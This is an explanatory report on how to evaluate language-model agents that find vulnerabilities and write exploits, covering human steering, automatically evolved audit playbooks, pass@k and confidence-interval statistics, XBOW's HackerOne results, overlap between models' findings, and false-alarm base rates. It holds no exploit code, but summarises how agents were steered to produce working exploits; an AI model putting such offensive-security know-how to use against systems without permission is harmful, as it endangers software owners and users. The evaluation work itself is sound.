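Eight months later, Heelan needed much less steering. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) describes how he built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and asked them to write exploits for a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. One of his agents, also based on Opus 4.5, had found the zero-day. The exploit-writing agents produced more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six and Opus 4.5 in four.

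This time a program checked the results. In one scenario, the exploit had to open a command shell, which QuickJS cannot normally do. The checker sent the shell a command to connect to a particular network port and waited for the connection. Its arrival showed that the exploit worked, so nobody had to read the agent's explanation to find out.

Heelan still chose the target, set up the environment and wrote the checks. But he no longer had to pick the good output from dozens of bad ones, which had been the most demanding part of the o3 experiment. He warns that QuickJS has less than a tenth as much code as the JavaScript components in Chrome and Firefox.

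### Interventions during a run

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, compared people, agents and a combination of the two on 17 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges worth 7,700 points. They ran a 24-hour competition at a university, where participants could use a chat assistant based on Claude models. They also ran 12 combinations of agent and model on the same challenges without human help.

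The best agent, a commercial one running Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. Its developers then had it retry the five challenges it had failed, this time watching it work and stepping in when it got stuck. It solved two of them and reached 5,700 points, enough for first place.

One of these was a reverse engineering challenge, a program with a window that revealed the flag to anyone who entered the right password. The agent worked in an environment without a display, so the program would not start, and the agent spent its whole budget trying to fix this. On the second try, a human helped three times:

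1. He or she told the agent to stop trying to run the program and read its code instead.
2. When a firewall blocked a download, the human supplied the missing file, a well-known list of passwords.
3. Once the agent had worked out the decryption, the human prompted it to look at more of the code. It then discovered that the program made thousands of calls to a random number function, which it had to reproduce to get the password.

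The agent did nearly all the technical work, and "the agent recovered the password" would be a true summary, but it had failed the same challenge without these three interventions. Tang and colleagues did not give the agent another unaided attempt for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from trying again.

A human can be involved without steering the model. Many of the competitors pasted a challenge into the chat and asked for a solution. When the assistant suggested a command, they typically ran it and pasted the result back within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. An expert who reviewed some of the logs thought these users did little more than relay commands and results between the model and the computer.

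Users with more experience of using AI for security succeeded in 62% of their tasks, while those with little experience succeeded in 27% with the same models. The groups chose their own tasks and differed in other ways, so prompting skill may not explain the whole gap. But poor prompts and missing context often hindered the humans, which is one reason the unaided agent beat most teams. A failed attempt by an unskilled user is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

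Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, found a similar pattern in a competition that let teams choose how much control to give the model. The 17 teams that worked through a chat and ran the commands themselves solved an average of 2.7 of 16 challenges. Two teams with autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and three that combined the two methods averaged 7.7. With so few teams in the last two groups, the difference may only mean that the most capable teams built agents. Because a correct flag does not show who did the work, the organisers required complete logs and gave no credit for a flag if the logs did not show how the team had reached it.

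### People and models in reverse engineering

The most detailed experiment on such teams is about reverse engineering. Basque, Doria and colleagues describe it in *Decompiling the Synergy*, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2026. They first surveyed 153 people who had used language models for reverse engineering. They used the answers to build a tool with six functions, such as summarising a piece of code, renaming its variables and looking for vulnerabilities, and added a chat window for anything else.

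The researchers then gave two programs to 48 people, half of whom described themselves as experts and half as novices. Each program had 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines of code. Each participant analysed one program, chosen at random, with the language model and the other without it. Participants could read the code but not run it. Afterwards they explained in writing how to obtain a hidden flag, and two researchers graded each explanation out of eight points. The main measure was points per minute.

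Novices scored 0.04 points per minute without the model and 0.07 with it, a 98% improvement before rounding. With the model, they did about as well as the experts. The experts improved slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and a group of 24 is too small to exclude a modest benefit. The model saved experts time on standard algorithms such as Base64 decoding, but they spent longer on some of the program-specific code.

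The model also misled three participants, who described a buffer overflow that did not exist after the model had suggested one. They spent more than three times as long as average on the functions concerned. People who used the vulnerability search more also tended to understand the programs less well. This may be partly because people turned to it when they were already stuck. The search also accounted for only 34 of 1,517 uses of the model. Overall, participants made mistakes about what a program did in 10 explanations with the model and 10 without, so the model did not make such mistakes more common.

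Previous experience with language models made no measurable difference here, unlike in Tang and colleagues' competition. The tool's design may explain this, since much of the prompting skill was built in. Participants mostly clicked on functions whose prompts the researchers had written, and only about one use in 20 was a free conversation.

The experiment measures how much a model helps a person. Measuring how much the person helps the model would also require a group of models working alone. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues tested such a group in *Humans vs. Machines*, where nine models analysed the same two programs and the three strongest did about as well as the ten best people. These models were much newer than those Basque and colleagues had tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

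### What written instructions add

An expert can also write instructions for finding vulnerabilities and give them to an agent every time. Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*, measured how much such instructions help. They call the instructions a playbook, and their system, EvoHunt, writes one automatically.

EvoHunt starts with an empty playbook. One agent searches programs for vulnerabilities, another compares its reports with the known answers, and a third revises the playbook to prevent similar failures. EvoHunt then tests the old and new versions on the next batch of programs and keeps the better one. Humans wrote the basic prompts for the three agents, but not the playbook. The training material was 813 serious vulnerabilities disclosed from 2023 to 2025.

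Wang and colleagues then froze the playbooks and tested them on 371 vulnerabilities disclosed in the first four months of 2026. They ran each model with and without a playbook, keeping its scaffold the same, so the difference in results shows what the playbook added. They also gave the playbooks to two smaller models, adding some notes adapted to each model.

| Model | Playbook | Target flaws found | Found with a full working exploit |
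|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own | 23 | 23 |
| GLM-5.1 | None | 36 | 18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Its own | 42 | 31 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-5.4's | 19 | 17 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | GLM-5.1's | 24 | 15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | None | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GPT-5.4's | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GLM-5.1's | 17 | 7 |

A playbook of instructions alone nearly quadrupled the number of target flaws GPT-5.4 found. GLM-5.1 gained much less, but it found more flaws without a playbook than GPT-5.4 did with one. The two models ran in different scaffolds, so their tools may account for some of the difference. The small Qwen models gained more from GLM-5.1's playbook, which spells out every step, than from GPT-5.4's, which leaves more to the agent's judgement.

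Much of GPT-5.4's gain came from better choices about which findings to report. The share of its findings that the grader accepted as serious vulnerabilities rose from 10.7% without the playbook to 27.1% with it. Reviewers also checked a sample of accepted findings that did not match the target flaw. Without the playbook, 29% of the sample were false alarms. With it, none of 25 were, although the true rate could still be around 10% given such a small sample. For GLM-5.1, the false-alarm rate stayed at about 45%. With its playbook, GPT-5.4 therefore did some of the sorting that Heelan had done by reading.

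The agents found more than the low totals show, because the test counted a real vulnerability as a miss unless it was the expected one. EvoHunt also led to 28 confirmed disclosures in 18 open-source projects.

Instructions can also make an agent miss a flaw. In about 2% to 7% of cases, an agent found the target without a playbook and missed it with one, probably because the playbook focused it on other parts of the program. Wang and colleagues trained each playbook only once, so another run might produce a better or worse one. GPT-5.4 graded all the results, including its own, though the researchers checked its verdicts for consistency.

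### When steering counts as part of the system

People who build security agents can reply that steering written into a scaffold is a legitimate part of the system. Fort similarly wrote that the system mattered more than the model. A company that scans its own software with such a tool wants it to find flaws, and has little reason to mind that some of the skill came from the tool's designers. This is a good argument when the steering meets three conditions.

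Designers have to settle on a scaffold before they know the answer. If they keep adjusting it until it finds a particular flaw, they may have built their knowledge of that flaw into it. Heelan already knew about one flaw when he chose a depth of three, so that choice does not meet this condition for that flaw. His 12,000-line prompt meets it for the new flaw, because he could not have adapted the prompt to a flaw he had yet to discover.

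The steering also has to work on new targets. An instruction to look for use-after-free flaws is reusable, because a scaffold can give it to the model for any program written in C. The scaffold can also tell the model to look for ten other types of flaw in turn, but that takes ten more searches, each with its own false alarms. Heelan's explanation of ksmbd is less reusable, because a person or a model would have to write a new one for each program. The three interventions in the password challenge responded to one agent's particular mistakes, so the result should be credited to the human and the agent together. EvoHunt does well on this condition, although a quarter of the projects in its test had also appeared in training, with different vulnerabilities.

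Finally, the total cost should include the cost of steering. Training both EvoHunt playbooks cost roughly $1,400 in subscriptions, of which about $800 was for GPT-5.4's. Spread over the 371 test cases, $800 is a little over $2 each, about the median cost of running the agent on one case. Over 10,000 cases, it would be eight cents each. Human time per result does not fall in this way if every new result needs an expert's attention. If about one report in 50 is correct and each takes 15 minutes to check, an expert would spend more than 12 hours for every real flaw.

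Competitions can enforce the first two conditions. The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, required teams to build systems that found and patched flaws on their own. The teams had to build whatever they knew about finding flaws into the software before it received the programs. According to Irregular, the finalists' systems detected 86% of the planted vulnerabilities in the last round, up from 37% a year earlier.

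Even when steering meets all three conditions, the results are weak evidence of what the model can do on its own. GPT-5.4 found 23 flaws with the playbook, but someone who runs it without the playbook should expect about six. However, the playbook is a text file that anyone with a copy can give to another model, so an expert may have to contribute a method only once for people without that expertise to use it.

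Newer models also need less of this help. Forescout found in its 2026 tests that Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities without complex prompts, so inexperienced attackers could use them to do the same. Heelan expects human steering to matter least where an agent can try many solutions in private and a program can check each one, as in writing exploits. He is less sure that this applies to moving through a company's live network, where one wrong action can alert the defenders and end the attempt.

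## Selective reporting and what a few successes prove

Even when nobody guides the model, a team can make a rare success look typical by repeating a task many times and publishing only the attempt that worked. Readers need to know how many attempts the team made, because an agent that almost always fails will still succeed occasionally.

### How pass@k grows with the number of attempts

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. If it makes k attempts, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

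If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. At 8%, the rate at which o3 found the known flaw in Heelan's experiment, the chance is 99.98%.

| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8% | 57% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
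| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

After 1,000 attempts each, an agent that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds 1% of the time will almost certainly both have at least one success to report.

Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from recorded runs. The obvious way is to put the observed success rate into the formula, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced the original Codex, shows that this gives too low a figure on average. It uses a different estimator. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate is

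1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only failures. Each group is itself a set of k independent attempts, so it consists entirely of failures with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging over all the groups doesn't change that expected value, which is why the estimator is unbiased.

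For example, suppose one of ten runs succeeded and the evaluator wants pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 126 of them leave out the success, so the estimate is 50%. The simple formula, 1 − (1 − p)^5, gives only 41% when p is 10%. It underestimates on average because its curve flattens as p rises, so an observed rate that is too high by chance raises the result less than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it.

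*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the estimator also needs many more runs than k. With one success in ten runs, the estimator puts pass@10 at 100%, because the only possible group of ten runs includes the success. But an agent with a true success rate of 10% would fail all of its next ten attempts about a third of the time. The runs also have to be separate attempts, and the paper criticises evaluators who count each test case that a single program passes as a new attempt.

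### When many attempts are harmless and when they are costly

Failed attempts matter little if a cheap automatic check can find the one that worked. Suppose an attempt costs $1, succeeds 1% of the time and always produces a report. A success takes 100 attempts on average, so it costs about $100 if a program can check the reports for almost nothing. If an engineer who earns $100 an hour has to spend 30 minutes on each report, it costs about $5,100.

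XBOW, which sells an autonomous agent for attacking web applications with their owners' permission, relies on such checks. For example, cross-site scripting is a flaw that lets an attacker run JavaScript in another user's browser. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, an automated browser confirms a report of this flaw by visiting the page and detecting whether the script ran. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads work on the agent, attributes its success to checks like these. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, he advises people "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability". However, XBOW does use a language model for some of its checks.

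The check has to be accurate as well as easy to run. If 1% of attempts succeed and the check wrongly accepts 1% of the failures, about half of the accepted results will be wrong. More attempts will not improve that proportion.

The burden is very different for a company that receives reports from strangers. The software company Elastic received over 1,390 vulnerability reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, and blames language models for making reports so easy to write. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, a senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report. At that rate, 1,390 reports would take 700 to 1,400 hours, roughly one engineer's full working time for those six months. Elastic has since built an agent that assesses a report for about $2 and agrees with its engineers 85% of the time, but a human still decides on every report. The people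 who send the reports neither do this work nor pay for it, so they have little reason to limit their attempts.

Companies that search for flaws themselves can have the same problem. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that by late May 2026, outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 of the 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found in open-source projects.

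A single attempt can also be expensive. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) reports that each attempt by Mythos Preview at a simulated network attack cost $12,500. The model succeeded three times in ten, so each success cost more than $40,000 on average.

### Selection across targets, models and teams

The same arithmetic applies when the attempts involve different programs, models or research groups. Suppose 20 teams each let an agent search one project, with a 5% chance of finding a serious flaw. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If only one team succeeds and publishes its find, and the other 19 move on without reporting their failures, readers will see only the success. Nobody has hidden anything, and the successful team may not know about the others.

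Researchers call this publication bias, the tendency for successful results to be published more often than failures. It affects success rates as well as single examples. Suppose the 20 teams each make ten attempts with an agent whose true success rate is 10%, and a team writes a paper only if at least three attempts succeed. There is a 77% chance that at least one team will write a paper, and the published success rate will average 32%, about three times the true rate, even if each paper reports its own ten attempts accurately.

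Selecting the best of several models has a similar effect. If ten models each have a true success rate of 30% and each attempts a task ten times, the top scorer will average 5.3 successes. Reporting only the top score makes that model look almost twice as good as it is. If the same model is tested again, its score will probably drop to about three.

Selection across targets is harder to correct for, because some programs are much easier to attack than others. A company can scan a thousand projects, find flaws in the 20 with the weakest code and publish only the findings from the three most famous. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, a post about the Mythos Preview announcement on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, describes a "barrage of hair-raising anecdotes" and notes that there is no count of the model's false alarms. Lbath and colleagues recommend that anyone who finds vulnerabilities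 with language models publish how many targets and reports each result comes from. According to their survey, a company's own report can establish a capability if it covers hundreds of results and gives the denominator.

### XBOW's rank and its success rate

In mid-2025, XBOW's agent reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to look for vulnerabilities in their products, often for a reward. In *XBOW on HackerOne*, Waisman (2025) announced that the agent had since ranked first worldwide for the second quarter, and took this as proof that AI could perform "at the highest level of security research".

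A rank like this is based on the number of successes, regardless of how many targets the participant searched. A person who tests 20 applications and finds flaws in ten has a much higher success rate than an agent that scans 10,000 and finds flaws in 500, but the agent will rank far above her. XBOW's agent could scan thousands of applications at once. HackerOne had hundreds of thousands of potential targets, and XBOW built a scoring system to choose promising ones, using signs such as login forms and the technologies a site ran on. XBOW's account doesn't give the total number of targets scanned, so outsiders can't calculate the agent's success rate.

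According to the account, XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, and the companies that received them had reached a decision on 886.

| Decision | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged (mostly acknowledged but not fixed) | 303 |
| Duplicate of another report | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

Lbath and colleagues report that 72% of the agent's reports were judged genuine. This is better evidence of the agent's precision than its rank, because it has a stated denominator and outsiders made the decisions. But the figure depends on how one treats duplicates. The 72% counts them as genuine (130 resolved + 303 triaged + 208 duplicates = 641 of 886). Counting only the resolved and triaged reports as genuine gives 49%, and leaving duplicates out altogether gives 64% (433 of 678). Counting duplicates makes sense for judging whether the agent can recognise a real flaw,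 since somebody else had reported the same one. The 49% is more useful to a company that wants to learn about flaws it has not heard of.

Some of the "informative" reports may have described real flaws, since XBOW says many concerned types of flaw that a company's rules excluded. However, XBOW's security team reviewed all the reports before submitting them, as HackerOne's rules required. The 72% therefore describes the agent and its reviewers together, and XBOW does not say how many reports the reviewers held back. XBOW also wrote that the companies had confirmed every submission as a real security issue, but its own counts contradict this.

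The owners of live systems accepted more than 400 of the agent's reports of flaws. That is far stronger evidence than a few published examples, and it shows that the agent could find real flaws in large numbers. But neither the rank nor the 72% measures what share of the flaws in a given application the agent would find.

### What three models found in the same code

That share, the recall, is hard to measure in real software because nobody has a complete list of the flaws. For this reason, the internet company Cloudflare refuses to state a recall figure for its own vulnerability-finding system in *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026). However, comparing what several models find in the same code gives some idea of how much each one misses.

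In November 2026, the security company Echo published a comparison of Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Each model used the same scaffold to search three widely used open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Echo sells a product that runs several models together, so it has a commercial interest in showing that one model is not enough.

The models produced 446 raw findings. Echo then removed repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and problems that an attacker could not reach, which left 121 distinct findings (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*). Of these, 100 were each found by a single model, 20 by two models and one by all three. IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), which carries Echo's announcement, adds that all three models initially agreed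 on eight findings, but the filter removed seven of them. Agreement between models therefore did not guarantee that a finding was correct.

Smith (2026), in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, describes a bug that only Mythos reported. A 512-byte input can crash a service that uses one of the projects to add files to an archive. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it while looking for a different kind of attack. An account of this bug alone would suggest that Mythos was by far the best of the three. But GLM-5.3 also found problems that the other two missed, and its search cost about $22, compared with $303 for Mythos.

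The overlap limits the models' average recall. Counting each finding once for every model that made it gives 100 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 1 = 143, or about 48 per model, which is 39% of the 121 distinct findings. If all 121 are real, average recall is at most 39%, because any flaw that all three models missed would raise the total above 121.

The small overlap suggests that the models missed many flaws. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the size of an animal population. If they mark the animals they catch and rarely catch a marked one again, there must be many more they have not caught. Suppose the projects contain N flaws and each model independently finds each flaw with probability r. Exactly one model should then find 3r(1 − r)²N of the flaws, and exactly two should find 3r²(1 − r)N. Dividing the second number by the first gives r/(1 − r). In Echo's results this ratio is 20/100, so r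 is 1/6 and N is 288. By this estimate, each model found about 17% of the flaws, and all three missed about 167. Under the same assumptions, all three models should share about 1.3 findings, and they shared one.

This is only a rough estimate. Recall could be lower than 17% because some flaws are easier to find than others, which leads models to find the same ones. It could be higher if the models tend to search different parts of the code, or if many of the 121 findings are wrong. If half of the findings reported by only one model were false alarms, recall would be about 29%.

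Echo tried to exploit only the 55 of its 121 findings that the models had rated high or critical, and confirmed 31 of those at high severity. Thirteen did not work, and 11 did much less damage than reported. Echo's announcement gives the confirmed share as 26%, which counts all 121 findings, but the share of the 55 it tested is 56%. GLM-5.3 wrote the exploits for these tests, although Echo considered it the least reliable of the three models at judging what could be exploited. Some of the 13 may therefore be real flaws for which it failed to write a working exploit.

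Other tests also suggest that a single model misses many flaws. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested whether models could find places where a user can open somebody else's data by changing an identifier, such as an account number. Mythos found 13.9% of the known cases and Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%. The test covered only this type of flaw.

### Different results from the same model

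Echo ran each model only once per project, so some of the disagreement between models may just be variation between runs. This variation is large. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans with GPT-5 mini, each of which reported between 125 and 147 findings. Together they reported 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in all ten scans and 55 in only one. On average, three scans recovered about 76% of the 243, and five about 86%. Cloudflare estimates that one run of its early system found only about half of what several runs did, and that the flaws it found tended to be the simpler ones.

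Language models reproduce some findings much more consistently than others. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells code-scanning tools, ran each scan five times. Of the 158 model findings that Snyk's conventional scanner also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the models' other findings, half appeared in only one run and 14% in all five. These may be false alarms or real flaws that the scanner misses. Demonstrations usually feature flaws that existing tools had overlooked, so published findings may be among the hardest to repeat.

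*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reduces the problem by running 24 configurations twice each and counting only flaws that an external check confirmed. Of the 265 confirmed flaws, 14% were found by only one model, compared with 83% in Echo's test. The more models search the same code, the less likely it is that only one will find a given flaw. If each model found a random sixth of the flaws, 82% of the finds would be unique to one model in a test of three models, but only about 6% in a test of 24. Echo's 83% is therefore largely a result of testing only three models, and is not a good measure of how differently the models reason. Even in the larger study, the best configuration found only 60% of the 265 flaws in its two runs combined.

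This variation can be useful to someone who has time to check the results. The training company PentesterLab (2026) summarises a test in which the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Combining the three runs gave more reports to check, but for most models it also caught substantially more of the vulnerabilities than a single run.

### What ten or fifteen attempts can show

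An evaluation with few attempts leaves the true success rate uncertain, even if the testers publish every result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If testers repeated the evaluation many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The best-known formula takes the observed rate q from n attempts and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n). It works badly for small samples. For 13 successes in 15 attempts, it gives a range of 69% to 104%. The Wilson interval avoids such impossible values by calculating the uncertainty from each possible true rate p instead of the observed one. It includes every p for which the difference between q and p is at most 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

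(q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 21% to 100% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 13 of 15 | 87% | 62% to 96% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 641 of 886 | 72% | 69% to 75% |

Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten and six of ten attempts in AISI's simulated network attacks. Although the second result is double the first, two equally capable systems would differ by at least three successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time. TrustedSec's *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* gives each model 100 attempts at each challenge for this reason, since the difference between 10% and 30% on ten runs is just two successes. Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many attempts.

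Even a few hundred attempts are too few to distinguish models of similar skill. Lbath and colleagues cite a test in which GLM-5.3 developed complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. The margin of error for GLM-5.3 is about three percentage points, which is larger than the two-point gap, so the test does not show which model is better.

The calculation also assumes that the testers would have published any result, and that the tasks are a random sample of those the testers care about. If a team made 40 attempts and mentions one, the interval for "1 of 1" is meaningless. The interval allows for luck, but it cannot correct for an unusually easy set of tasks. GPT-4 scored 13 of 15 on disclosed vulnerabilities that Fang and colleagues had selected, but on vulnerabilities chosen by date, the newer GPT-4o scored far below 62%, the lower end of the interval for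 13 of 15. In XBOW's case, the decision about duplicates changes the result by 23 percentage points, while the interval allows for only about three.

A good average result on a small sample can also hide failures in particular categories. Elastic improved its agent's accuracy from 75% to 84% on a sample of 300 reports, then ran it on more than 3,300. The larger test showed that the agent accepted too many false reports of injection flaws and rejected too many real reports of cross-site scripting, problems the first sample was too small to reveal.

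### No successes, and many runs on one target

When every attempt fails, the true success rate may still be above zero. Statisticians often use the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on that rate at about 3/n after n failures with no successes. This limit is the rate p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, so pn is about 3.

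After ten failures, the success rate could still be as high as 26%. After 100 failures, it could still be as high as 3%, and an agent with a 3% success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluation that records 100 failures and a later demonstration that shows one success can therefore both be accurate, even if the model hasn't improved.

Running an agent many times on the same target does not make up for testing it on too few targets. If an agent finds the flaw in one program in 90 out of 100 runs, testers know its success rate on that program quite precisely but know almost nothing about how often it would succeed on other programs.

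Suppose an agent always succeeds on three of ten programs and never on the other seven. With ten runs on each program, it succeeds in 30 of 100 runs, for which the table above gives an interval of 22% to 40%. But the nine repeat runs on each program give the same result as the first, so they add no evidence about how many other programs the agent could handle. That estimate rests on three successes in ten programs, with an interval of 11% to 60%.

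Most agents are less predictable than this, so extra runs on the same target add some information. If each target gets m runs and their results have a correlation of ρ, N runs give about as much information as N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 100 runs, ten per target and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 18 independent runs. Testers who have 100 runs and want to know about software in general therefore learn more by spreading them across as many different programs as they can.

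### What one success proves

A verified success proves that the model could complete the task with the scaffold, budget and human help it had. The harder the task is to complete without skill, the more skill a success demonstrates. Guessing can produce a correct answer to a true/false question, but not a working browser exploit. Even if the exploit took 1,000 attempts, the one that worked shows that the system could carry out every step.

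A single success is sometimes enough to settle a decision, because the decision would be the same at any plausible success rate. Suppose an AI company tests a new model before release, and it produces one working exploit for a popular browser in 1,000 attempts at $20 each. The Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 0.02% to 0.6%, so a success would cost an attacker between about $3,500 and $113,000 on average. Many criminal groups and governments could afford even the higher figure, and they could use a program to check which exploit works. The company therefore has good reason to add safeguards before release, and a more precise estimate would probably not change its decision.

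The success rate matters more when a failed attempt can alert the defenders. Suppose an attacker keeps trying until an attempt succeeds or the defenders notice a failed one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the defenders notice a failure with probability d, the attacker succeeds before being noticed with probability p / (p + (1 − p)d). When d = 0.05, this probability is 17% for p = 0.01 and 95% for p = 0.5. Defenders cannot tell from one published success which of these two attackers they are facing.

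## Grading: false alarms and patches that do not fix the flaw

A success rate also depends on what the grader counts as a success. When a model looks for flaws, its score may or may not account for false alarms. When it writes patches, the grader may accept any patch that stops one crash, or may require much more.

### How a good detector can be wrong 99% of the time

Suppose a project has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a vulnerability. A detector flags all ten, but it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,990, which adds 999 false alarms. Only ten of its 1,009 reports are right, so its precision is about 1%. An engineer who spends half an hour checking each report would need about 50 hours per real flaw.

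Now suppose a tester gives the same detector ten vulnerable functions and ten sound ones. It flags all the vulnerable functions and, on average, one sound one. Its precision is now 91%. The detector is no better than before, but the base rate, the share of functions that are vulnerable, has gone from 0.1% to 50%. With a base rate b, a recall r and a false-alarm rate f, the precision is

br / (br + (1 − b)f)

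When flaws are rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than recall. The table shows its effect for a detector that always finds all ten flaws in the project with 10,000 functions.

| Sound functions wrongly flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 999 | 1% |
| 1% | about 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 50% |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 91% |

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose a scaffold tries to trigger each of the 1,009 suspected flaws, confirming nine of the ten real ones and wrongly confirming one in 1,000 of the others. That leaves nine real flaws and about one false alarm, with one real flaw missed.

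Accuracy, the share of all functions judged correctly, is a poor measure here. The detector is correct on 90% of the functions, while a program that never flags anything is correct on 99.9% of them.

The base rate also differs between projects. With 100 vulnerable functions instead of ten, the same detector would have a precision of 9%. As maintainers fix a project's flaws, a tool's precision on that project tends to fall even if the tool stays the same.

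### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2, and graded their explanations as well as their verdicts. Its framework, SecLLMHolmes, contains 228 pieces of code: 48 written by hand, 30 from real projects and 150 altered versions that test whether small changes confuse a model. The handwritten ones come in pairs, one vulnerable and one patched.

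All eight models had a high rate of false alarms and flagged patched code as still vulnerable, as most models later did in AISLE's test. Even when a model correctly called code vulnerable, its explanation was often wrong. For example, a model might call a function vulnerable because it writes a password to a log, when the actual flaw is that it copies too much data into memory. A grader who checks only the verdict would count this as a success, even though a developer who followed the explanation would change the logging and leave the flaw in place.

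Every model also changed its answer between runs on at least one test. Changing function or variable names, or adding library functions, could lead PaLM2 to a wrong answer in 26% of cases and GPT-4 in 17%.

If a model's answers vary between runs, the tester needs a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model flags a vulnerable function in 60% of runs and a sound one in 10%, and the runs are independent. If the tester runs the model five times on each function and counts a function as flagged when any run flags it, the model catches 99% of the flaws but wrongly flags 41% of the sound functions. If at least three runs must flag the function, the model catches 68% of the flaws and wrongly flags 0.9% of the sound functions. In the project with 10,000 functions, the two rules produce about 4,090 and 86 false alarms. In practice, voting will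 help less than this, because a model that misjudges a function once will probably misjudge it again.

The models Ullah and colleagues tested could only read the code, whereas current agents can try to trigger a flaw before reporting it. Lbath and colleagues report that a security firm confirmed 96% of the findings of Aikido Attack, a commercial agent. They also report that 94.5% of the reports from a scaffold running the openly downloadable DeepSeek V4 Pro proved true. Outside firms confirmed a similar share of the Mythos Preview findings they assessed. These figures measure precision, so they don't show how many flaws the agents missed.

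### What maintainers receive

By October 2024, the reward programme for finding vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had received 477 reports, according to *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024). The maintainers confirmed 73 (about 15%) as vulnerabilities. Another 92 described ordinary bugs, and nearly all the rest described no problem. In 2025, the confirmed share fell to about 5% as people sent in many poor reports written with language models. The project ended the programme at the start of February 2026.

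By April, Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, had changed his view. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he writes, "The slop situation is not a problem anymore." Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, almost all of them written with some help from AI, and the share of reports confirmed was back to 15% or 16%. People from more than 20 other projects told him they had seen the same change. In October, Stenberg announced a release that would fix 22 vulnerabilities.

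The 5% was a poor measure of what language models could do because it covered reports from everyone, including people who hoped for a reward and had not checked the model's output. Models improved at about the time curl stopped paying rewards, so the recovery does not show how much each change contributed.

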